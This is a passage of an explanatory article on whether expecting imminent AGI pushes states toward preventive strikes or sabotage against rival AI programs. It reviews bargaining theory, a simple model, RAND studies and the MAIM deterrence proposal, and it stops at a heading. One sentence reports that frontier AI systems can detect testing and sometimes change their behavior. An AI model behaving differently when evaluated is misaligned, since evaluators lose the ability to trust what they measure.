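# Does belief in imminent AGI make preventive action against rivals more likely?

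## What are the warnings, and who gives them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Some security analysts warn that leaders who expect AGI soon, and who believe it will determine which country dominates the rest, will be tempted to sabotage a rival's program, strike it, or cut off its supplies before the rival finishes.

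The argument is that waiting looks fatal to leaders who believe both that AGI is a few years off and that whoever gets it first will dominate everyone else, because if they let a rival finish first, they may never get another chance to resist. Options they would have rejected as reckless a year earlier, such as a cyberattack on a rival's AI laboratory or a missile strike on a data center, start to look like the careful choice. Leaders on the other side can follow the same reasoning, so they hide their facilities, hurry, or strike first.

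Leaders who believe AGI is imminent could take preventive action against rivals even if AGI is decades away or turns out to be a disappointment. Karl Mueller makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that an AGI-enabled strike that disarms a nuclear power may be a technical fantasy, but the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could still provoke an attack.

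AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if the technology really gives its holder a decisive military advantage, as advocates of an American race claim, Chinese leaders would be rational to see an American project as a threat to their country's existence. Paul Triolo (2025) warns in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan when they otherwise would not have considered it. They might do so because the most advanced AI chips come from factories there.

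The step from thinking that waiting is fatal to deciding that an attack is prudent looks weakest to medium-term sceptics and believers alike.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list reasons why leaders might never take preventive action against a rival. Leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction. A cyberattack might not work. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But the three researchers point out that American leaders did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders would be especially likely to do so again if they could see that the other side's best AIs were rapidly improving themselves.

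### Terms, and two beliefs that come apart

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the same paper, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI.

A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack uses force because the rival seems about to attack. If a government bombs a data center because a model in training there might give its rival dominance in two years, the attack is preventive. If it bombs the same data center because the rival is about to launch a cyberattack from it, the attack is pre-emptive. Writers on AI often blur the two. Triolo, for example, speaks of "preemptive" attacks on data centers, but the case he describes, a rival getting close to AGI,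 is a preventive one. The difference matters here because a preventive attack depends on a forecast, and therefore on what leaders believe about the future.

The argument depends on two beliefs. The first, imminence, is that AGI will arrive within a few years. The second, decisiveness, is that whoever gets it first will gain a large and lasting advantage over all rivals. In the extreme case, called a decisive strategic advantage, the lead is large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

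The warning depends on a leader believing both that AGI is imminent and that it will settle the world order. A leader who expects AGI in two years but thinks every large country will have it before long, like electricity, has a reason to invest and no particular reason to attack anyone. A leader who thinks AGI will settle the world order, but not until about 2060, has time to catch up, spy or negotiate, and the forecast may well be wrong.

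Some people hold one belief without the other. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes that AGI would be decisive. He argues that it will not give anyone a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal, because nobody can test such a strike in advance and the defender can answer with decoys, randomized movements, air-gapped systems and other means of delivery. The Trump administration in 2025 seemed closer to the opposite case. Its July action plan treated AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. Yet the plan never mentioned AGI, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, and Dean Ball, who worked on it, told the magazine that most officials thought talk of a runaway "intelligence explosion" was overblown.

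In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one. Someone who expects this will tend to believe both that AGI will arrive soon and that it will leave one side far ahead.

### Why there is something to hit

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) writes that companies currently build better AI models by amassing specialized chips in massive data centers, where they train, improve and run the models. The largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on these data centers in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A rival can therefore try to slow AI development by damaging the data centers or cutting off their supply of chips.

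Military strikes have already damaged data centers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls data centers costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and recounts how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. The strikes interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iran was retaliating in a war already under way, not trying to stop AGI, and Iranian state media tied the attack on the Bahrain site to its support for American military operations.

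### Who gives the warning

People with very different views of the technology give similar warnings. Some doubt that AGI is near. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war at Georgia Tech, puts the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. Lindsay fears that officials who believe the hype will miscalculate and end up in long, bloody wars that AI does not win for them.

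Lindsay's estimate depends a good deal on his definition of AGI. He means a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas. Kreps and colleagues found that most contributors to their collection meant a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. A government could have reason to panic about a system of this second kind long before any system met Lindsay's definition.

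Triolo's position is roughly similar to Lindsay's. He calls the timing and implications of a Chinese AGI advantage speculative, but grants that AGI now looks achievable much sooner than experts thought five years earlier. He worries most that, as companies approach something that might count as AGI, neither Washington nor Beijing will know how far ahead the other is.

Other analysts take no position on when AGI will arrive. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd introduce a RAND research program that treats AGI as a technically credible possibility but leaves open when, or whether, it arrives. They reason that governments that assume AGI will not come will have no ideas ready if it does. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash, also at RAND, ask whether states would go to war over AGI if the "technology futurists"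 are right about the balance of power. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will emerge.

Other warnings come from people who expect AGI soon and fear the race for that reason. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecasts in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat superintelligence as a real possibility and think destabilizing AI developments could raise the odds of great-power conflict.

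| View of timing | Examples | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is not near, or its timing is speculative | Lindsay; Triolo | Leaders act on hype or on guesses about a rival's progress |
| No position | Mitre and Predd; Burdette and Demelash | AGI arrives and governments have not thought through the pressures toward force |
| AGI is coming soon | Brundage; Hendrycks and colleagues | A real race produces accidents, sabotage or a first strike |

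These writers agree less than the table makes it seem. Lindsay's solution is to give up the belief, which Brundage can't recommend because he thinks it is true. The newsletter Import AI describes the resulting dilemma for people who take powerful AI seriously. They can explain to policymakers how much it will change the world, and perhaps start the chain themselves, or they can keep fairly quiet and hope that things stabilize once it arrives. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, thinks the most dangerous time is a long, murky period before AGI, when each side misjudges the other. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, which is close to the reverse of Brundage's advice.

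### How the belief reached Washington

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, began a classified planning process for AGI's possible arrival. Sullivan told TIME that officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out how the United States and China would likely respond to each other.

The best-known public statement came in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that automated AI researchers could then quickly develop superintelligence. The essay also claims that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive advantage over rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes its claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" as a good summary of the case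 for racing. Rendall and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner among the writers who think advanced AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. Aschenbrenner concluded that democracies had to win the race. Critics argue that a Chinese reader who accepted the same premises would have every reason to stop them.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a non-binding recommendation for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, so the comparison is likely to alarm a rival.

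By September 2026 President Donald Trump was talking in similar terms. On September 13 he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Nine days later he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins." Transcriptions of the speech differ in places (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026), but Innocent's *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026) has the same words. Trump also claimed to lead China "by a lot" (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026) and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

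This is about as plain a statement of decisiveness as a head of government could make. It is weaker evidence of belief in imminence, since none of these remarks gives a date. Trump also did not threaten force over AI. It is unclear, too, how sincerely officials in Washington hold the belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It acknowledges that some advocates have legitimate concerns and that others want contracts. Officials who repeat the story only to get a budget passed would not use force because of it, but Chinese officials have to guess whether they mean what they say.

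There is less evidence that China's leaders hold the same two beliefs. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Triolo suspected in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the American idea of a decisive advantage but had not thought through its implications.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

Most of these warnings date from 2024 and 2025, and the case for expecting AGI soon has become stronger since. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In autumn 2026, Rendall and colleagues report that estimates have dropped quickly, that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it is already here. AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI, which is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop that Lindsay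 treated as a big "if" in November 2025. Frontier systems can frequently detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior accordingly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and AsiaOne reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. That same month the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told senators that Congress had about a year to act, according to Stan. A leader who expects AGI within a few years now has much more evidence than trend lines and company promises. This progress lends less support to the belief that AGI would be decisive, because a nuclear-armed rival might still be able to hide its weapons, copy the technology or catch up.

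## Why can expecting a rival's gain in power make attacking now look rational?

War is destructive, and both sides usually know that before it starts. Suppose two countries quarrel over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it and would lose 20 in the fighting, win or lose, so each can expect 30 on average from going to war. Both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 30, such as an equal split of 50 each, so it is puzzling that countries fight at all.

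James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" gives two main answers to this puzzle. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies them to superintelligence. Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power.

One reason is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff. If they disagree about who would win, they will also disagree about what settlement is fair. Delaney argues that AI makes this worse because satellites can show roughly how much computing power a data center holds, but not which algorithms run there or what the resulting models can do. This gap in knowledge will widen once companies keep their best models for internal use, though a few well-placed spies in the rival's leading project would narrow it.

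The other answer is the commitment problem, which matters more here. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails. Even if the rising state sincerely offers its neighbor a generous share forever, nothing will stop it from taking the share back in ten years, when it is far stronger. The neighbor can foresee this, so it compares a war now with the terms it will get later, when it will be too weak to insist on better ones.

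An expected shift in power can lead to conflict even if neither side lies or miscalculates. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats Robert Powell's 2006 work on this problem as the canonical example of bargaining that collapses into conflict even though both sides have complete information. Better intelligence alone therefore cannot solve the problem. In Powell's account, the danger comes from a shift in power that is both large and fast. If the shift is slow, the rising state can keep the peace by making a modest concession each year.

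### Why promises about AGI are especially weak

Other countries can normally punish a government that breaks a treaty, for instance by cutting trade or military cooperation, but they could do little to a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks it more than 50 percent likely that a country that developed superintelligence alone would get such an advantage. One reader, who had spent part of a year on the question, put the chance under 10 percent, because almost nothing superintelligence might provide would reliably remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But fear of such an advantage is enough to create the commitment problem, and Delaney's point about what rivals would fear holds on either estimate. Other countries would welcome a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave everyone else alone, but they could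 not accept having to depend on its goodwill.

Patell and Guest take the perspective of the country making the promise, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival (which they call "trampling"). They find two obstacles.

A country's good behavior today is poor evidence of how it will act if it is about to become much less constrained, because a government that intended to dominate its rivals would have every reason to behave well until it could. Financial pledges have a similar weakness, because if AI makes the economy grow enormously, a forfeit that looks ruinous now might be easy to pay by the time it is due. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

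The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Elections and retirements bring in new people, and the same people may want different things once dominance is within reach. No American president has held such power, so a foreign government has no past behavior to judge by and may assume the worst.

Leaders often make promises believable by making them in public, where breaking them is embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually hold each other to their promises because they expect to deal with each other again, but a country with overwhelming power may no longer care about future dealings.

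### Who starts preventive wars

Rendall and colleagues, citing Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), write that states have historically resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. Copeland argues more specifically that the states that start major wars are typically dominant military powers that believe their decline is deep and hard to reverse. One of his cases is Germany in 1914, which had a superb army and expected Russia to overtake it within a few years.

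Copeland's theory implies that the country more likely to attack is the strong one that thinks it is about to lose its position. In an AI race, that could be the United States, if officials came to believe that China was about to pull ahead. This differs from the usual picture of an AI race, in which the country that is behind panics and strikes.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in their 2014 article "Known Unknowns" that a state's buildup of power is usually a choice. A state would do better not to start one if its rivals could see it clearly and would attack to stop it. Large, visible buildups should therefore be rare when rivals could fight a preventive war with few losses, because the threat of war deters them. The dangerous case is a buildup that a rival suspects but cannot confirm. The state may go ahead in the hope of not being caught, and the rival may attack a program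 that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

AI development seems especially hard for rivals to monitor, because a data center training a strategically important model looks much like one answering customers' questions in satellite images.

### A simplified model

The model below illustrates how strongly a state would have to believe in its rival's coming gain in power for attacking now to look rational. The numbers are invented and are not estimates for the United States or China.

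Two countries, one of them declining, divide a stake worth 1 today and V in the future. If the declining country fights now, it wins everything with probability p, and the war reduces its payoff by c. If it does not fight, its share of the future stake may fall by Δ, and it believes this will happen with probability q.

Fighting yields p(1 + V) − c.

To keep the peace, the rising country can give up all of today's stake, worth 1. It cannot commit to a future division, because that will depend on who is strong then. The other country therefore gets at most 1 + (p − qΔ)V by waiting.

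The declining country fights when the first amount is larger than the second, which happens when

qΔV > (1 − p) + c.

Attacking now can look rational to a state that expects to lose more by waiting while its rival gains power than it would give up by fighting. By fighting, it gives up the part of today's stake that it could have had peacefully, plus the cost of the war.

Let p = 0.5, c = 3, Δ = 0.4 and V = 10. The right side is then 3.5. A government that sees a 50 percent chance of the fall (q = 0.5) expects to lose 2.0 by waiting, which is less than 3.5, so it waits. A government that is 90 percent sure of the fall (q = 0.9) expects to lose 3.6, so it attacks. The two cases differ only in what the government believes, and the choice switches from waiting to attacking at q = 0.875.

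An attack leaves both countries worse off than a deal could. The whole stake is worth 11, and if each side loses 3 in the war, only 5 is left, or an expected 2.5 each. The rising country would gladly promise its rival 4 of the 11 and keep 7. But it would have to hand over most of that 4 in the future, and by then it could refuse.

A state may also attack without expecting to win. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. In the model, a country with a 30 percent chance of winning will still attack if it is 90 percent sure of losing its entire share of a future worth 15.

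Speed matters for the reason Powell gave. If the same fall of 0.4 came in four steps of 0.1, with a chance to renegotiate before each, the expected loss at any one step would be at most 1.0, well below 3.5, and the rising country could keep the peace by making concessions at each step.

### What goes into q

The belief that a rival's AI will become a threat depends on several separate judgments. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary might doubt that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would want to use it against anyone. A leader who is 90 percent sure of each of these, given the ones before, is only 73 percent sure of all three together. That is below the tipping point of 87.5 percent. It is hard to be nearly certain that all three are true, which is one reason to expect fewer preventive wars than the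 theory alone suggests.

Patell and Guest add that an adversary might expect America's advantage to be temporary, in which case American promises would only need to hold until the adversary caught up. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders could let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy what they can, and count on China being better at using the technology. An attack would then be counterproductive, since it would destroy the research China hoped to exploit.

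In the model, uncertainty sometimes keeps the peace. A government at q = 0.5 waits, but if a spy brought it proof that the rival's program would succeed, q would rise to 1, the expected loss would rise to 4.0, and it would attack. Delaney favors more transparency about frontier AI overall but concedes that it could backfire in this way. Debs and Monteiro's argument goes in the opposite direction, since a rival that knows its program is visible may never start it. The difference is timing, because openness can deter a buildup early on, but once nobody is willing to stop a program, openness about it may just tell the other side that it is running out of time.

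RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* likewise describes two possible effects of uncertainty about what AGI will be able to do. It might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is.

### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so c = 3 is far too low for the losses from a war between them. If c is 20 instead, the right side of the inequality becomes 20.5. The left side cannot exceed 4.0 even when the government is completely certain, so attacking is not rational at any value of q.

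This result depends on the stakes as well as on the damage war would do. If leaders believe the future is worth 60 times the present, because they expect AGI to cause explosive growth, then war looks rational again once they are about 85 percent sure. A good reply is that a nuclear war would also destroy much of that future, so the damage from war (c) should rise along with the value of the future (V). The barrier to war then holds, but only while leaders expect retaliation to work, which is why it matters so much whether they think AGI could blunt a nuclear arsenal.

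A government loses much less by sabotaging its rival. Suppose a cyberattack would remove a fraction e of the expected shift, at a loss of s to the attacker. The attacker gains on balance when eqΔV is greater than s. With e = 0.2 and s = 0.1, this is true when q is above 0.125, so a government that sees only a one-in-seven chance of its rival succeeding has a reason to sabotage it.

| Belief that the fall will come (q) | Wait, at best | Sabotage | War, c = 3 | War, c = 20 |
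|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 5.58 | 2.5 | −14.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 | −14.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.02 | 2.5 | −14.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | −14.5 |

Belief in a rival's coming dominance should therefore produce covert action long before it produces war. In the table, a government with a workable sabotage option never prefers war, however certain it is, even when the losses from fighting are only 3. War becomes tempting again if sabotage stops working, for example because the rival has dispersed and hidden its facilities. If the cyberattack is half as effective (e = 0.1), a fully certain government gets 2.3 from sabotage and 2.5 from war.

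Mueller, writing in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, reaches a compatible conclusion without a formal model. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest conflicts to deter because they would so clearly be destructive. Limited attacks may look safer, cheaper or easier to conceal, and an attacker with almost nothing to lose has little reason to hold back even when the chance of success is tiny. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not help much, because a state that is losing the race would gladly accept damage to both AI programs if the leader's suffered more. But attacks small enough to hide may also be too small to accomplish much, which means that a low s in the model tends to come with a low e.

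The sabotage column leaves out escalation. Suppose each cyberattack has a 1 percent chance of setting off the war, a loss of 20. The belief needed to justify sabotage then rises from 0.125 to about 0.37. If the chance is 5 percent, sabotage is never worthwhile, even for a government that is certain. So the conclusion that sabotage comes first depends heavily on leaders thinking they can contain it, and Mueller warns that small conflicts can turn into large ones. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a formal analysis with more moves, finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

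### The RAND study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a RAND study, first released as a working paper in May 2025 and later as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The study's framework has four variables, which Import AI quotes from the later version:

- the kind of shift in power that the state expects;
- how effective the different ways of preventing it would be;
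- how much those ways would cost;
- how inevitable the state thinks conflict with the rival is, where "conflict" includes a rival that makes extortionate demands once it is stronger.

In the simplified model, the expected shift is qΔV, and effectiveness and cost are p and c for a war and e and s for sabotage. The last variable is fixed in the model, which assumes that a stronger rival will always use its strength to take more. Real states do not assume that about everyone. Britain and Canada have not thought about bombing American data centers, although an American monopoly on AGI would also shift power away from them. If a government saw only a 50% chance that the rival would exploit its advantage, the expected loss in the model would halve, and at a war cost of 3 even certainty about AGI would not justify an attack.

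In their working paper, Burdette and Demelash then considered three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to preventive war. They judged war unlikely overall, but thought a preventive war was more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. It analyzes three scenarios for preventive "military action" and compares the likelihood of preventive attacks rather than preventive wars, so the comparison also covers strikes that do not escalate into war.

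The finding about monopolies implies that the likelier attacker is a country that already has AGI and wants to stop anyone from catching up. In the usual story, a desperate China strikes an America that is about to win. The simplified model suggests that a country with AGI is more likely to attack because it no longer has to guess whether the technology works. If AGI has also improved its weapons, it has a better chance of winning and less to fear from the war. With p at 0.8 and c at 1, the belief needed for an attack drops from 0.875 to 0.3. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also allows that preventive attack could appeal to a state that had developed AGI and was determined to keep its lead.

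However, a war cost of 1 is so low that it makes sense only if the rival has no nuclear weapons or AGI has largely neutralized them. The finding may be most worrying for countries without nuclear weapons that try to follow the leader, although the leader would still have to worry about those countries' allies.

In the later version, Import AI reports, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Each of these beliefs raises the expected loss from waiting. Explosive growth raises V, military advantage raises Δ, rapid change removes the option of a gradual settlement, and a lasting lead makes the loss permanent.

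But if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the pressure to attack eases, because a country that is behind can hope to catch up. Making AI infrastructure harder to destroy would also lower the risk. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this idea into a full strategy.

According to RAND researchers quoted in Import AI, leaders might "roll the iron dice" only if they believed both that AGI will put them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force can prevent this without escalating to a general war that would destroy them anyway. American and Chinese leaders would find it very hard to hold both beliefs at once, and this is probably the best single reason to accept that war is unlikely.

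Patell and Guest note that writers differ dramatically on how high this risk is, and place Burdette's work at the low end and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a low probability of war is compatible with a high probability of sabotage, and even a small chance of nuclear war is a great deal of expected harm.

### What the theory leaves out

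This reasoning assumes that governments estimate their chances sensibly and act on those estimates, but they often do neither. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. One could also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already penetrated its networks. In the model, each side might put its own chance of winning at 0.8, and a war that looked unattractive at even odds would start to look worthwhile to both.

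Governments can also misjudge who is acting. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company could thus raise a foreign government's q by announcing a commercial product. Chinese leaders might also make the opposite error and doubt, as Mueller suggests in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private American laboratory.

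The model leaves out domestic politics by treating a country as a single person with a long life. Real leaders have terms of office, and most of the harm from war falls on other people. These facts could raise or lower the risk of an attack. A president with three years left may care little about the balance of power in 2045, which amounts to a low V. With V = 4 and a war cost of 3, no degree of belief justifies an attack. But a leader who expects to lose office, or worse, for "losing" the AI race has a personal incentive to gamble on an attack, one the country does not share. Officials and companies whose budgets depend on the threat also have an interest in keeping the leader's estimate of q high.

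Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that leaders may never take the danger seriously enough for any of this to matter. A reader of Delaney argues more specifically that even very advanced AI will look from abroad like a harmless commercial product, and that militaries will adopt it as gradually as they adopted computers. If so, no event would resemble a rival's first nuclear test.

Gradual change is less reassuring if beliefs change suddenly, as they may. A government that has ignored AGI for years could change its mind within a week after a major cyberattack or a leaked report that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Its q would jump from near zero to near one, without a period in between when the government might have negotiated, spied or thought about what to do.

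## What is the doctrine of mutual sabotage, and does it prevent war or invite it?

A government that came to believe in AGI within a week would have to improvise its response. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan for settling the rules beforehand. Its centerpiece is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime of deterrence by sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The plan also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

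Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the world, since states can attack each other's AI projects and will have strong reasons to do so. They also want governments to make it more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that several responses have confused this forecast with the recommendation. Someone could expect the sabotage and think it would be a disaster, or like the idea and doubt that any government would carry it out.

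### Why rivals would attack an AI project

The argument starts from what a country could do if it alone had superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly invent "superweapons" and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They think the speed of invention would matter more than any particular weapon. Because of the commitment problem, rivals could not rely on a promise of good behavior, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.

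A lead of a few months does not obviously give anyone this kind of power. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and they doubt that either country will pull far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, could widen the gap. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked about doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

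Developers would also be more likely to lose control of their AI during a recursion, because they would be letting it design its successors with little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja think this risk would give even the country's allies good reason to be alarmed.

The last step in the argument is that sabotage is possible. Data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

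This argument depends mostly on the belief that AI could let one country dominate others, although a government that rejected that belief might still fear a runaway AI in another country.

Imminence also matters because sabotage works best while AI development depends on huge, visible clusters of chips. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms, better hardware and training across scattered sites will eventually make those clusters unnecessary. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI for a while but not to stop it permanently. A government that expects AGI in 2045 cannot count on its rivals still having clusters worth sabotaging by then. MAIM makes the most sense to leaders who believe AGI is both imminent and decisive, and they are also the most likely to panic.

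### The ladder and its upkeep

States would start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, gives two reasons for escalating gradually. It gives the other side chances to back down, and it lets the attacker, who does not know what will work, find out whether it needs to go further.

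Hendrycks and colleagues say that states would have to do a good deal to keep mutual sabotage stable. States should discuss the escalation ladder in advance and tie its steps to concrete security interests, so that neither side mistakes a minor attack for the start of a war. They should build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should allow inspections and checks on the location of chips, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs a chatbot. They should also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation.

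Under mutual sabotage, a government would leave its most valuable new industry vulnerable to an enemy. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for accepting this kind of vulnerability. It limited missile defenses because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites the treaty as part of the effort to keep nuclear deterrence stable.

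### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is aimed at | The attacker's cities and society | The rival's AI project, and other targets if that fails |
| When the blow falls | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How a state sees a violation | It detects the missiles in flight | It infers one from chips, data centers, spies and inspections |
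| What the blow does | Punishes an attack | Prevents a capability |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

Under nuclear deterrence, a nervous leader can afford to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

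V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. Suppose that I is 10 and D is 100. If the strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to exceed 120. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize has to exceed 1,000. Countries therefore invest heavily in second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, because it keeps π low.

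The formal analysis assumes that nothing comparable protects the loser of a race to AGI. Under that assumption, the winner dominates in every domain and the loser cannot retaliate, so a country gains no safety by waiting. Someone who accepts this could see MAIM as an attempt to restore a penalty for moving first while the leader is still vulnerable. But rivals have to impose that penalty early, which gives a frightened government a reason to act on suspicion.

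Mazarr's main objection to the Cold War analogy, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain from a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of the contrast. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching device and say that MAIM rests on "preemption" rather than retaliation. They compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program, though strictly speaking both are preventive rather than preemptive. Since MAIM does not depend on retaliation, critics cannot refute it just by showing that it lacks a second-strike capability. But the Iranian example is not very comforting, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and by March 2026 it was at war.

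### Self-defense or aggression

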